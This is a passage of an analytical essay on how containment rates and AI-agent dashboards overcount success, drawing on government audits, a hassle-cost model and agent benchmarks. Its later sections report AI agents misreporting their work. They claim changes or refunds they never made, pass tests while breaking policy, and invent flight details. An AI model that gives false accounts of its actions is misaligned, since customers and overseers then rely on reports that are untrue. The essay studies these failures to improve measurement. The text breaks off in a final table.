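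A small laboratory study shows that counting clicks can be a badly misleading way to measure satisfaction. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues gave 60 people short tasks, such as finding the score of a recent game, and asked how satisfied they were. The participants clicked on nothing after 95 percent of their queries, yet they were satisfied with 71 percent of the tasks. A results page could often answer these tasks directly, so the percentages don't describe ordinary searches.

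Williams and colleagues also built a classifier that separated good from bad abandonment with 75 percent accuracy, using how people swiped and how long each answer was visible on the screen. Total time on the page had no significant correlation with satisfaction, either in the laboratory or in a larger set of logged queries labelled by paid judges. This is a reason not to rely on durations alone, although reading a page is different from listening to a menu. The first two judges of each logged query agreed only 73 percent of the time on whether the user had been satisfied, and a classifier can't be much more trustworthy than the labels used to test it.

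*Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) takes account of how an abandoned query relates to the user's earlier ones. A call centre could similarly treat a customer's third silent exit in a day differently from her first. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (2016), Khabsa, Crook and colleagues still called predicting good abandonment a hard problem, which earlier studies had attempted only offline.

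Call centres should therefore not correct inflated containment rates by counting every silent exit as a failure. Hanging up after hearing a post office's opening hours is the telephone version of a good abandonment. As in web search, the type of request gives some indication of whether the caller got what they needed. Silence after a question about opening hours is more likely to mean success than silence after a report of a missing parcel.

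### Setting limits when no method is decisive

Each method misses different customers, so a company can combine them to find the lowest and highest number who could have given up. Suppose that a parcel firm's phone menu contains 1,000 calls in a week. The firm first sorts them by the evidence it has:

| Evidence | Calls | Did the caller give up? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery records show that the firm did what the caller asked | 230 | No |
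| Caller hung up before the menu gave any information or completed any task | 150 | Yes |
| Caller heard some information, then contacted the firm about the same problem within a week | 120 | Yes |
| Caller heard some information and never got in touch again | 500 | Unknown |

Between 270 and 770 callers gave up, or 27 to 77 percent. Some of the 150 who hung up early may have been interrupted. They still left without what they came for, but the firm shouldn't blame the menu for all of them. The 120 repeat callers belong in the lower limit only if staff have checked that the second contact was about the same problem.

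The firm can narrow the range by phoning a random 200 of the 500 unknown callers. Suppose it reaches 150 of them and 45 say their problem was never solved. If all 50 people it couldn't reach had their problem solved, 22.5 percent of the unknown group gave up, and if none of them did, 47.5 percent gave up. For the whole week, this gives a range of 38 to 51 percent, which sampling error widens to roughly 35 to 54 percent.

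Two hundred telephone calls would cost about $1,200 at $5.91 each, the price of a Postal Service conversation about a parcel. The firm would learn that more than a third of contained callers gave up, even though its containment rate counts those callers as successes. It still wouldn't know whether the share was 40 or 50 percent, but the result may be enough to justify rewriting the menu.

If the range for the new menu is 30 to 48 percent, it overlaps with the range for the old menu, so the true share could have risen and the firm can't tell whether the new menu is better. It can get a clearer answer by assigning callers to the two menus at random, as with a holdout group, and following up a sample from each in the same way. It would then only have to assume that the people it couldn't reach differ from those it reached in the same way in both groups. It shouldn't assume this if one menu makes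 it harder to reach a representative, because callers who gave up in anger may also be less willing to answer when the firm calls.

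## Why the counts lasted and how errors came to light

Call centres could have replaced containment with a better measure by 2002, yet the Postal Service still counted hang-ups as successes in 2021. The main reason is probably that the people who choose the measure rarely suffer from its errors. The usual way of planning a call centre also makes a caller who gives up look like a welcome drop in workload, and some companies gain when customers stop trying.

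### Savings in one budget, losses in another

In the invented call centre that hid the option to speak to a representative, fifty more callers gave up each day. If none of them rings back, the call centre saves about $296 a day, which shows up in that month's wage bill. If one of the fifty takes away business that would have brought in $300 of profit over the next few years, the company loses more than it saved that day. But that loss appears later, in the sales figures, where nobody is likely to connect it with a phone menu.

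The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) describes a similar split inside HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority. In 2021 HMRC agreed to save £75 million a year on customer service by 2024–25. When the government later asked for more savings, HMRC protected its tax compliance work, and the target for customer service rose to £149 million. If worse service makes people pay the wrong tax, the loss appears in a different account. HMRC estimates that tax lost through taxpayers' carelessness rose from £8.1 billion in 2019–20 to £10.7 billion in 2021–22. If poor service caused even 6 percent of that rise, it cost more than the £149 million. Nobody knows whether it did, since HMRC reported in 2018 that its research had found no causal link between its phone service and compliance, but called the research inconclusive.

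Customers' time doesn't appear in any budget. In 2022–23, callers spent 7.0 million hours waiting to speak to HMRC's representatives, who spent 4.7 million hours handling calls.

HMRC added to the problem by budgeting for staff reductions before it knew how many calls its online services would prevent, so it had already spent the savings when the calls kept coming. The National Audit Office advised it to plan cuts only once the improvements had taken effect.

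### Callers who leave and ring again

The Erlang-A queueing model gives managers another reason not to worry about callers who hang up, because it assumes that they never ring again.

Suppose that 1,000 people a day need to speak to a benefits office that can serve 600 of them. If nobody rings again, the office loses 400 calls a day. Now suppose that 80 percent of the people who hang up try again the next day. Once the load has settled, the number of calls per day, X, satisfies

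X = 1,000 + 0.8 × (X − 600)

which gives 2,600 calls a day. The table compares the two assumptions for offices of different sizes.

| Calls the office can serve per day | Abandoned if nobody rings again | Calls per day if 80% ring again | Abandoned if 80% ring again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40% | 2,600 | 77% |
| 800 | 20% | 1,800 | 56% |
| 900 | 10% | 1,400 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 0% |

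A manager who uses the standard model and hires enough people to serve 800 calls expects to lose one call in five, but loses more than half. Under both assumptions, the same number of people never get through, 400 a day in the smallest office. The standard model's error is in the load, and therefore in the number of representatives needed to reach a target.

*Due Process on Hold* builds a fuller version of this for the SNAP food-assistance programme. Its model treats calls as a continuous flow and includes people who redial, people who must ring again because an interview raised a new question, and people whose benefits come up for renewal every 6 to 12 months. Daw, Pache and Zhou fitted it to data from *Holmes v. Knodell*, a lawsuit about Missouri's SNAP call centre. Missouri had 200 to 300 staff spread over several tasks and estimated that it needed more than 400 for interview calls alone.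 The researchers suspect that this estimate came from Erlang-A. The new model predicts that the state could reach the same performance with fewer extra staff if it also changed its procedures, for example by shortening calls or making renewals less frequent, but Missouri hasn't tested this.

The lawsuit also shows how such a failure can escape official checks. Applicants had to complete an interview, but callers abandoned 32 percent of the calls that reached the interview queue, and some plaintiffs rang ten to twenty times. Up to half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview, so Missouri turned people away without deciding whether they were eligible. Federal quality checks on SNAP concentrate on payment errors rather than on eligible households that never manage to finish an application. A court, not a quality check, found that the call centre had violated applicants'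 right to due process.

### How a company can profit from hassle

Missouri had nothing obvious to gain from its callers' frustration, but a company that owes its customers refunds might benefit from frustrating them. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) analyses complaints departments with two levels.

1. A dissatisfied customer first reaches a representative who may offer only limited compensation.
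2. To get more, she has to take her claim to a manager, which costs her time and annoyance. Dukes and Zhu call this a hassle cost.
3. She goes on only if she expects to gain more than the hassle is worth to her.
4. If she stops, the company keeps the difference between what she accepted and what the manager would have paid.

*Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, a talk abstract (Dukes, 2016), presents this structure as the one that minimises payouts while still honouring legitimate complaints. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) gives the example of a call centre whose representatives could offer replacements or look up an order, but callers who insisted on a refund had to ring the company's US headquarters during business hours.

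A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much the design can save. Suppose 100 customers each have a broken $60 kettle. The representative can offer a $20 voucher and the manager can refund the full price, so a customer who goes on to the manager gets $40 more. Thirty of the customers would give up $10 to avoid the extra effort, another 30 would give up $30, and the other 40 would give up $50. In the last column, the company makes the manager harder to reach, which raises each of these amounts by $20.

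| | Representative can refund | Only the manager can refund | Manager is harder to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who get $60 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Customers who settle for $20 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| Company pays | $6,000 | $4,400 | $3,200 |

In symbols, a customer goes on to the manager if q(H − L) > h, where H is what the manager can pay, L is the representative's offer, q is the chance that the manager agrees and h is the customer's hassle cost. The arrangement isn't purely exploitative, because it also discourages false claims. Somebody whose kettle works may have a one-in-five chance of fooling the manager, so she can expect to gain $8, which isn't worth the effort to anybody in the example. A summary by the University of Minnesota, where Zhu teaches, lists the deterrence of illegitimate and less severe claims among the study's findings.

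*Why is customer service so bad?* cites surveys and studies suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs than others, and people with higher hassle costs are less likely to pursue a claim.

Dukes and Zhu write about human staff, but a chatbot that can't issue refunds is like a first-level representative who can't offer compensation. When a customer gives up there, the company saves a second representative's time and the refund, and its containment rate rises. A manager who looked into these cases might find claims that the company ought to pay. A software supplier paid per resolution has a similar but smaller incentive.

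The model shows what a company could gain from the practice but doesn't establish that any particular company planned it. Competition should limit the practice. RetailWire reports Zhu's view that businesses competing for market share often prioritize customer service, though he suspects that even Amazon may offer less if its competition weakens.

A company that doesn't know about its failures may report the same containment rate as one that profits from them. The two are easier to tell apart once somebody has shown them the failures, because the company that didn't know has good reason to change its measure, while one that gained from the old measure has reason to defend it. Most of the organisations below partly changed their measures and partly defended them, so they are hard to classify.

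### Commonwealth Bank of Australia's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank claimed that the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says instead that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and had told team leaders to answer the phone. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank refused to be open about call volumes.

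By 21 August, about a month after the announcement, the bank had reversed the job cuts. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised, offered the 45 people a choice of staying, moving to another job in the bank or leaving with a payment, and said it would review its internal processes. According to the union, managers admitted that they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

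Both sides' figures could be right. If customers made 5,000 more calls a week than before and the bot handled 2,000 of them, representatives would still have received 3,000 more. The bank would then have counted the bot's calls correctly but mistaken them for a fall in the total. The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) describes the 2,000 as an expected reduction. If that is right, the bank may have had no count at all.

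The claimed saving also looks small compared with the planned job cut. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours a week. Removing 2,000 calls a week would replace them only if each call took up 51 minutes of paid time. The Postal Service's parcel calls took less than eight minutes. Bank calls may be longer, and representatives don't spend every paid minute on the phone, but 2,000 calls still seems too few to account for 45 jobs. The bank may have had other, unpublished reasons for the cut.

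Information Age mentions that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also rehired some customer-service staff after replacing them with chatbots. Rehiring alone isn't evidence of a wrong count, since a company may want people back for work it never claimed the chatbot could do.

### HM Revenue & Customs' phone lines

HMRC has tried since at least 2012 to move taxpayers from the telephone to its website and app. In 2023 it introduced "digital containment" figures, which measure the share of users who did not ring one of the five main helplines within seven days. The National Audit Office reports that this share was 97 percent for the app and 94 percent for the online tax account. HMRC also reported that 66 percent of people who used its chatbot in 2022–23 didn't ask for a representative.

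HMRC could not tell whether any of these people had solved their problem. It didn't know whether they wrote a letter instead, and its systems could not follow a customer from one channel to another. The auditors put 53 routine tax questions to the chatbot and judged that about half would need a representative. If real users asked similar questions, the chatbot could have solved at most about 50 problems in every 100 conversations, so at least about a quarter of the 66 contained conversations would have failed. The auditors chose the questions, so the real share could be higher or lower.

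HMRC plays callers recorded messages that point them to its online services. At first callers could stay on the line afterwards, but HMRC began to end some calls after the message. By 2023–24 a third of all calls ended this way. Only 28 percent of callers who heard such a message were satisfied, compared with 63 percent of those who spoke to a representative. HMRC did not know how many of the callers who heard a message succeeded online.

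These callers also disappear from HMRC's main measure of its phone service. "Adviser attempts handled" is the share of callers who get through after hearing the messages and choosing to speak to somebody. The National Audit Office's figures for 2023–24, in millions of calls and scaled up from eleven months, show what that excludes:

| Outcome | Calls |
|---|---|
| Ended after a message about other services | 12.3 |
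| Heard a "busy" message | 3.0 |
| Caller hung up in the queue | 4.9 |
| Representative answered | 16.3 |

Representatives answered 45 percent of all calls. Leaving out the first row gives 16.3 / 24.2, or 67 percent, which matches the rate HMRC reported. If HMRC had ended another 3 million calls with a message, all from people who would otherwise have failed to get through, the rate would have risen to 77 percent without any more people reaching a representative.

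In summer 2023, HMRC gave two working days' notice of a three-month closure of its helpline for people who file their own tax returns. It expected the closure to improve its reported phone performance, partly because it could move staff to other lines and to a backlog of letters. Afterwards it judged the trial a success, because people still filed their returns and paid their tax. But it hadn't asked the organisations that help taxpayers. Some of them had received many more calls on their own helplines, and HMRC didn't count those calls.

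Tax bodies and charities objected during the trial. They objected again in March 2024, when HMRC announced that it would close the line for six months of every year, and HMRC dropped the plan one day later. The National Audit Office published its findings that May, at least five years after HMRC began ending large numbers of calls with a message.

The savings also fell short. Representatives answered 22 percent fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, but each call took 21 percent longer, so the total time spent on calls fell by only 6 percent. Calls may have grown longer because the easy questions had moved online, and because callers who had struggled to get through had saved up several questions. HMRC attributed 72 percent of calls in 2023–24 to "failure demand", which includes its own mistakes and delays, customers' errors and people checking on progress.

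#### The dispute over intent

In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, took up the audit in *HMRC Customer Service and Accounts* (2025). It concluded that HMRC had been too willing to let its phone service fail in the hope of forcing people online. HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, called the committee's claims "completely baseless" and said waiting times had fallen by 17 minutes since the previous April, according to the BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service*. The committee's chair stood by the report in an exchange of letters, which Markson describes in *PAC chair defends criticism of HMRC's customer service approach* (2025).

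The audit supports part of each position. HMRC closed lines to encourage people to use its online services. But it also spent an extra £36 million on temporary staff in 2023–24, which suggests it didn't want the phones to fail. It seems fairer to say that HMRC was short of money and had a measure that made restrictions look better than they were.

In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government rejects the committee's recommendation to restore a waiting-time target. It argues that average waiting time covers only people who get through and leaves out those who hang up or hear a busy message. This objection is sound, but the government's preferred measure leaves out people whose calls HMRC ended with a message. HMRC also measures customer satisfaction, which covers some of these people. The government agreed that HMRC should find out, by March 2026, how far its online services can replace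 the telephone.

### Social Security's waiting times

The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits. Its main published figure for phone service in 2025 was the "average speed of answer", which fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 minutes in September. That summer the agency stopped publishing how long people waited for a callback.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) explains how the agency calculates the average. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the phone system offers to ring the caller back. If she accepts straight away, the agency counts her wait as zero. In fiscal year 2025, 23.8 million callers received a callback and 9.3 million stayed on the line until somebody answered. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives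 average waits of 111 minutes for callbacks and 59 minutes on the line. From these figures,

average with callbacks as zero = (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 = 17 minutes

average with the real wait for callbacks = (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) / 33.1 = 96 minutes

The agency's published average for the year was 15.9 minutes, so the zeros account for nearly all of the difference. The agency defines its measure as time spent actively on hold, and waiting for a callback is less of a burden than listening to hold music. But few people told that the average speed of answer is 16 minutes would expect to wait an hour and a half.

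Both averages leave out about 25 million calls that ended without service. Some callers hung up, missed their callback or heard a busy message. Others waited for a callback that never came, because the agency cancels the day's remaining callbacks in the evening.

The agency also reported that it served 68 million callers, 65 percent more than the year before. That count includes every call "handled" by automation. Those calls rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million, which adds roughly 31 million over a year. The total rose by only about 27 million, so the number served by employees must have fallen, from roughly 38 million to 33 million. The comparison is rough, because the agency changed phone systems between the two years and the auditors didn't check the earlier data.

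About half of the 68 million therefore dealt only with a machine, and the agency doesn't offer them its post-call survey. The 87 percent of respondents who said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact had all spoken to an employee. Nextgov reports that nearly 4 million people hung up on the automated system before getting help between May and September. At the year's average rate, automation would have handled about 14.5 million calls in those months, or roughly four for every hang-up.

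Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff exposed the problem in June 2025 by making test calls. They waited 105 minutes on average when they got through without a callback. The inspector general later found that callers who stayed on the line that month waited an average of 64.5 minutes, much less than the test calls suggested but nearly five times the published 13.3 minutes. Warren asked for an audit in July, and it appeared in December.

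The audit found the agency's published figures accurate, meaning the auditors got the same results when they applied the agency's definitions. It also found that service had improved, and the stricter measures support this. The average wait on the line fell from 100 minutes in January to 19 in September, and the wait for a callback fell from 152 minutes to 62. Part of the improvement came from moving about 1,000 employees a day from local offices to the phones, and the auditors didn't examine what happened to service in those offices.

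The Social Security Administration (2025) welcomed the audit as confirmation of its figures. It said that "average wait time" fell from 30 minutes to 7, but those are the figures for average speed of answer. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had told lawmakers that the agency changed what it published to avoid discouraging people from calling. Unlike HMRC, the agency had the missing figures, and it kept tracking waits for callbacks after it stopped publishing them. The agency's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* still uses average speed of answer to report progress on its phone service.

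### Answered calls that the IRS didn't finish

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reports how many calls it answers. The Washington Times (2025) describes an audit in which the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration listened to 831 calls from April and May 2024. In 15 percent of them, the connection dropped before the conversation was finished. A count of answered calls includes these because somebody picked up the phone.

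In 2025 the IRS answered 53 percent of calls to its main line for individual income tax. If 15 percent of those also broke off, the IRS completed about 45 conversations for every 100 calls. The 15 percent figure comes from an audit of five lines in an earlier year, so this is only an illustration.

IRS officials told the auditors that the agency's systems can't record why a call drops, and the auditors couldn't work it out either. A faulty line and a representative who hangs up to get rid of a caller would look the same. The auditors noticed the problem only because they listened to the calls, and the public learned of it in October 2025, about 17 months later. The IRS said it regularly reviews how representatives treat callers, and it agreed to annual refresher training, which may improve manners but won't show which calls were cut off.

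### A success that the records support

The National Audit Office also examined an HMRC service that did work. Parents used to claim Child Benefit through a largely paper-based system, which HMRC replaced with an online one in 2023. For the most straightforward claims, the time from application to payment fell from around 20 days to three. Between June 2023 and March 2024, parents made 79 percent of claims online. The system had cost £6 million to develop by September 2023.

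This is better evidence than a containment rate, because a parent who gives up on the form isn't counted as a paid claim. The auditors used HMRC's data, but they had no stake in a good result and criticised much of the rest of HMRC's service.

The design may explain part of the success. Staff who knew Child Benefit led the work, and they began with complicated cases because they thought a system that could handle those would also handle simple ones. The service texts parents about the progress of their claim, so they have less reason to ring. HMRC's new VAT registration system lacked this feature. It processed over 90 percent of registrations within its 40-day target, but businesses couldn't follow their application online, and many continued to phone or write to ask about it.

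The three-day figure covers only the simplest claims, and the auditors don't report how many parents started the online form but didn't finish it. The service is an online form backed by automated processing, so its success is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would do.

### Who noticed, and after how long

People noticed these errors through information from outside the count, such as a ringing phone, a test call or a recording, and never because the figure moved in a worrying direction. The times below run from the organisation's earliest known use of the count, unless the table gives another starting point.

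| Organisation | Who detected the error | After how long | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Its staff and their union | About a month | The bank reversed 45 job cuts |
| HMRC | Advice bodies and tax organisations, then auditors | At least five years | HMRC cancelled further closures but kept its phone measure |
| Social Security Administration | A senator's staff, then auditors | At least eight months to the test calls, 14 to the audit | The agency kept its measure |
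| IRS | Auditors who listened to calls | About 17 months from the calls to the news report | Annual refresher training |
| US Postal Service | Auditors | At least three years | Management promised new reports, and the recommendation was still open in March 2026 |

The bank's staff were the quickest to bring errors to light, probably because they were answering the calls that the bot was supposed to have eliminated and stood to lose their jobs. The auditors took longer, but they could demand data that outsiders never see.

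The table leaves out undetected errors, so it can't show how common errors are or how long they usually last. It also overrepresents public bodies, which have official auditors who publish their findings. The only company in it had a union that could take it to a tribunal. If a company has no such auditor or union and its customers give up without complaining, its managers may go on reporting a high containment rate for years.

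## How dashboards record a task completed by an AI agent

An AI agent's software logs each run, which is one attempt at a task, from the event that starts it to the agent's last step. Dashboards add up these runs. Like a contained call, a run can count as a success even if the customer still has the problem.

Suppose the carrier in the missing-parcel example now has an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can call tools, which are small programs for jobs such as looking up an order. The customer writes that her parcel hasn't come. She has ordered two things recently, and the agent picks the wrong one.

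| Step | What happens | What the software logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her email arrives and starts the agent | Run started |
| 2 | The agent looks up her orders and finds two parcels | Tool call, no error |
| 3 | The agent opens a search for the parcel she already has | Tool call, no error |
| 4 | The agent writes to her that a search is under way | Message sent |
| 5 | The agent reports that the task is complete and stops | Run ended, status "success" |

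The dashboard records one more successful run and two more successful tool calls. No tool malfunctioned, since the search tool opened the search that the agent requested. But the carrier is now looking for a parcel that is already in the customer's hallway, and the missing parcel is still at the wrong depot.

Dashboards may not record failures that happen before an agent's first step. Microsoft explains that an analytics session in Copilot Studio can't begin if the trigger, the event that should start the agent, fails. The analytics therefore cover only runs that started properly. If 100 customers send an email and 20 of those emails never start a run, a success rate of 90 percent means the agent succeeded for 72 of the 100 customers. Call centres that leave out callers who hang up in the menu have the same gap.

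### Signals that can stand for success

The word "success" in the last line of the log can rest on any of five signals:

| Signal | A failure it lets through | Call-centre counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| No error | The agent opens a search for the wrong parcel | The menu plays to the end, and the caller learns nothing useful |
| The agent's own statement | The agent reports a refund it never issued | The menu confirms a delivery that the post office never makes |
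| An automatic check of the result | The refund is in the ledger, but the rules didn't allow it | A completed transaction counts as a resolution |
| No human intervention | The customer gives up, or nobody was watching | Containment |
| A language model's judgement | The conversation reads well, but the agent made a forbidden change | A supplier's model approves the transcript |

Checking for errors takes almost no extra work, because software logs them anyway. The check detects crashed tools and expired passwords, but it misses mistaken actions that the tools carry out without an error.

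An agent's own account of what it did can be false. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) compared agents' claims with their actions in simulated conversations with airline customers. The claims did not match the actions in 7 percent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and 21 percent of runs with Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5 repeatedly promised a change after the customer had confirmed it, but never called the tool needed to make it.

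An automatic check uses evidence other than the agent's words, such as a payment ledger or the results of a software test. It is usually the best of the five signals, though somebody has to specify the right result beforehand. People who design tests for agents can do that, but a company whose customers write in with new problems every day usually can't.

The absence of human intervention is the same measure as containment, and it is even less informative when the agent runs overnight with no one there to step in. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a run in which a simulated customer made legitimate requests to cancel an order and return goods. A checking program had to approve each change, and it rejected the agent's attempts three times, twice because it found no proof of the customer's identity. She had proved her identity early in the conversation, but the program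 read only the latest messages. The agent gave up without making the changes, yet the log recorded a completed run and no block.

A company could require several signals at once, but the same failure often passes more than one of them. The run with the wrong parcel has no logged error, a confident closing statement and no human intervention. It would also pass an automatic check that confirmed only that a search exists, and not that it is for the right parcel. A language model that reads the whole log, including the list of two orders, is more likely to detect the mistake.

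### What the makers' dashboards count

In 2026 Salesforce introduced the "agentic work unit". Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) reports that the company wanted an alternative to counting tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, and presented the unit as a measure of output and impact. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines it as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent", which can be a prompt processed, a reasoning chain completed or a tool invoked.

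By this definition, the search for the wrong parcel counts as at least two units, one for each tool. An agent that noticed its mistake and opened another search would produce more units than one that chose the right parcel the first time. The most similar call-centre measure is the peg count, which recorded how often a menu played each prompt.

In August 2026 Salesforce reported a total of 3.8 billion units to date. Customers' use of its platform produced 1.6 billion of these in the first quarter, 111 percent more than in the previous quarter. Customer-service agents accounted for 232 million of the first-quarter units, or about 15 percent. Salesforce describes the unit as capturing the breadth of activity on its platform, and the count is a reasonable measure of that. It would measure impact only if somebody subtracted the units that had no benefit.

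On Salesforce's dashboard for a single company, the success rate counts each interaction, meaning one request and one response, as successful if its actions finish without an error. A customer can therefore have nine successful interactions and leave after the tenth without a booking. At the fictional resort on Salesforce's training page, the success rate is 71 percent, although abandonment has been rising for two weeks. The success rate doesn't help the analyst in the story, who finds the fault, an ambiguous instruction for booking water sports, by following the abandonment rate.

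Microsoft has separate reports for autonomous agents, which start work when an event occurs, such as an invoice arriving. Microsoft's list of metrics describes "run outcomes" as the equivalent of the resolution rate for these agents. Microsoft's *Analyze autonomous agents* describes a chart of those outcomes, the average length of successful and failed runs, and the share of tool calls that worked, but doesn't define a successful run.

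The documentation for another dashboard, which Microsoft provides for companies' IT administrators, does include a definition. The dashboard shows the percentage of sessions that "completed without errors, meaning the agent finished the intended task". This figure is labelled "Exception rate", presumably by mistake, since a high value is supposed to be good. The more serious problem is that an agent can stop without an error and still not have finished the intended task.

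ServiceNow's *AI Agent Analytics dashboard* sorts runs by status. Its example for one week has 20 successes, 5 cancellations and 1 error. The success rate is 77 percent if cancelled runs count as failures and 95 percent if they are excluded. The right choice depends on why people cancelled, which the status doesn't show. ServiceNow also displays an AI-generated estimate of how the customer would have rated the response.

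#### Hours saved by customers who gave up

Some dashboards convert runs into hours and money. Microsoft publishes this formula for agents that talk to people:

agent-assisted hours = (references to knowledge sources + weighted sessions without references) × 6 minutes / 60

A session without references counts as 1 if the agent resolved it, and as 0.7 if it escalated or the customer abandoned it. Microsoft's default time saving is six minutes, which companies can change.

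Microsoft gives the example of a customer-service agent that handles 10,000 sessions a month. In half of them, the agent cites two sources each, which makes 10,000 references. Of the other 5,000 sessions, the agent resolves 3,000, and 2,000 end in escalation or abandonment. Microsoft counts these 5,000 sessions as 4,400, which brings the total to 14,400. It converts that total to 1,440 hours, or six minutes each, and at $72 an hour values the agent at $103,680 a month.

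If all 10,000 customers had given up instead, the references would still count in full and the remaining 5,000 sessions would count as 3,500. The agent would be credited with 1,350 hours, only 6 percent less. If it cited three sources per session instead of two, it would gain another 500 hours, whether or not the third source helped anyone.

Partial credit for an escalated session can be fair, and Peterson and Suhm's measure of time saved also gave it. But their measure gave no credit for callers who hung up before completing any task, whereas Microsoft's formula values an abandoned session at 70 percent of a solved one.

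For autonomous agents, Microsoft's formula adds up time savings for sources consulted and actions taken. It requires a successful outcome only for sessions in which the agent takes no action, so the search for the wrong parcel would still count as time saved. Microsoft's *Analyze time and cost savings for agents* describes a calculator in which companies can set these savings themselves, per run or per tool. Microsoft does warn, in the article with the formulas, that claims based on theoretical time savings alone undermine credibility, and it advises companies to trace every indicator to a business outcome.

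#### Asking Claude whether Claude succeeded

According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, the company has its Claude model answer the same set of questions about every conversation in a sample, with separate questions for how complex the task was, how much autonomy the AI had and whether it succeeded. The sample contained one million conversations from Anthropic's chat application and one million transcripts from other companies' software, all from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

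Anthropic found that Claude generally succeeded, but less often on tasks that would take a person longer. After accounting for the failures, it cut its forecast of productivity gains by roughly half. Counting every attempted task as finished can therefore make an estimate far too high, and Anthropic published this correction even though it had a commercial interest in the higher number. The new estimate has the same weakness as other judgements made from transcripts, and it also relies on a Claude model to judge Claude's work.

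### Marking an agent by the final database

Researchers who test agents can avoid some of these problems because they choose the tasks and know the right answers. Tau-bench is a widely used test for customer service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The agent has the company's policy and a set of tools for reading and changing data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that, after the conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the company's database with the state it should be in.

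A later version, tau2-bench, has the same basic design. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a pass also requires certain statements about the run to be true. In some tasks, the policy forbids what the customer wants, so the agent has to refuse and leave the database unchanged.

This standard is much stricter than requiring a log without errors. An agent that opened a search for the wrong parcel would fail, because the search would be attached to the wrong record. An agent that only promised to open a search would also fail.

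Different sequences of actions can lead to the same database, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* goes too far when it adds that the comparison captures whether the agent carried out the correct sequence. An agent that changes an address without first checking who is asking leaves the same record as one that checks. The database also doesn't record false things the agent told the customer.

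Agents can pass by accident. Cao and colleagues found runs in which the simulated customer confirmed a change and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change, and some of these runs still passed.

### Passed runs that broke the rules

Several groups in 2026 went back to runs that had passed and checked how the agents had completed the tasks. Cao and colleagues did this for tau-bench with three models, each of which attempted every task four times. They had GPT-5 read the full record of each run and judge whether the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, took actions that matched its claims, reported the customer's data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. They call a run that passed but failed any of these six checks a corrupt success.

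| Model and type of task | Passed | Passed with no violation | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter rule also changes which model looks better. Mistral-Large-3 passes more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but it passes fewer without a violation. Its violations in airline tasks included wrong refund calculations and invented flight details.

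GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models being judged, which could have raised its score. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 94 to 95 percent of them, so most of the flagged violations are real. Reading flagged runs doesn't reveal the violations that GPT-5 missed, so the true rates may be higher. However, the rule disqualifies a run for an unanswered question as well as for a forbidden refund, and a company concerned only about forbidden refunds would find fewer corrupt successes.

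*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate on tau2-bench. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83 percent) broke at least one procedural rule, such as a requirement to get the customer's confirmation or use a particular tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the sample is small.

Other tests draw a similar distinction. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated businesses, uses the term "false-pass" for a run with the right outcome but a failed process check, and cautions that a false-pass is not in itself a finding of illegality. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that marking only the agent's final reply overstates success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for four systems, compared with a rule that also checks the steps and the resulting data. GPT-5 lost 16 to 21 points in the study by Cao and colleagues, but that study used different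 tasks and rules, so the smaller loss in *CRM-Agent-Bench* doesn't show that agents have become more careful.

### Four success rates for the same runs

Companies that can't check a final database often have a language model read the transcript and judge whether the task was completed. Im measured how much the scoring method matters by scoring the same 2,160 tau2-bench runs in several ways. The agents used GPT-4.1 and a smaller version, which was also the judge.

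Im's counts imply these success rates:

| Method | Runs that count as successes |
|---|---|
| Compare the database with the right final state | 53% |
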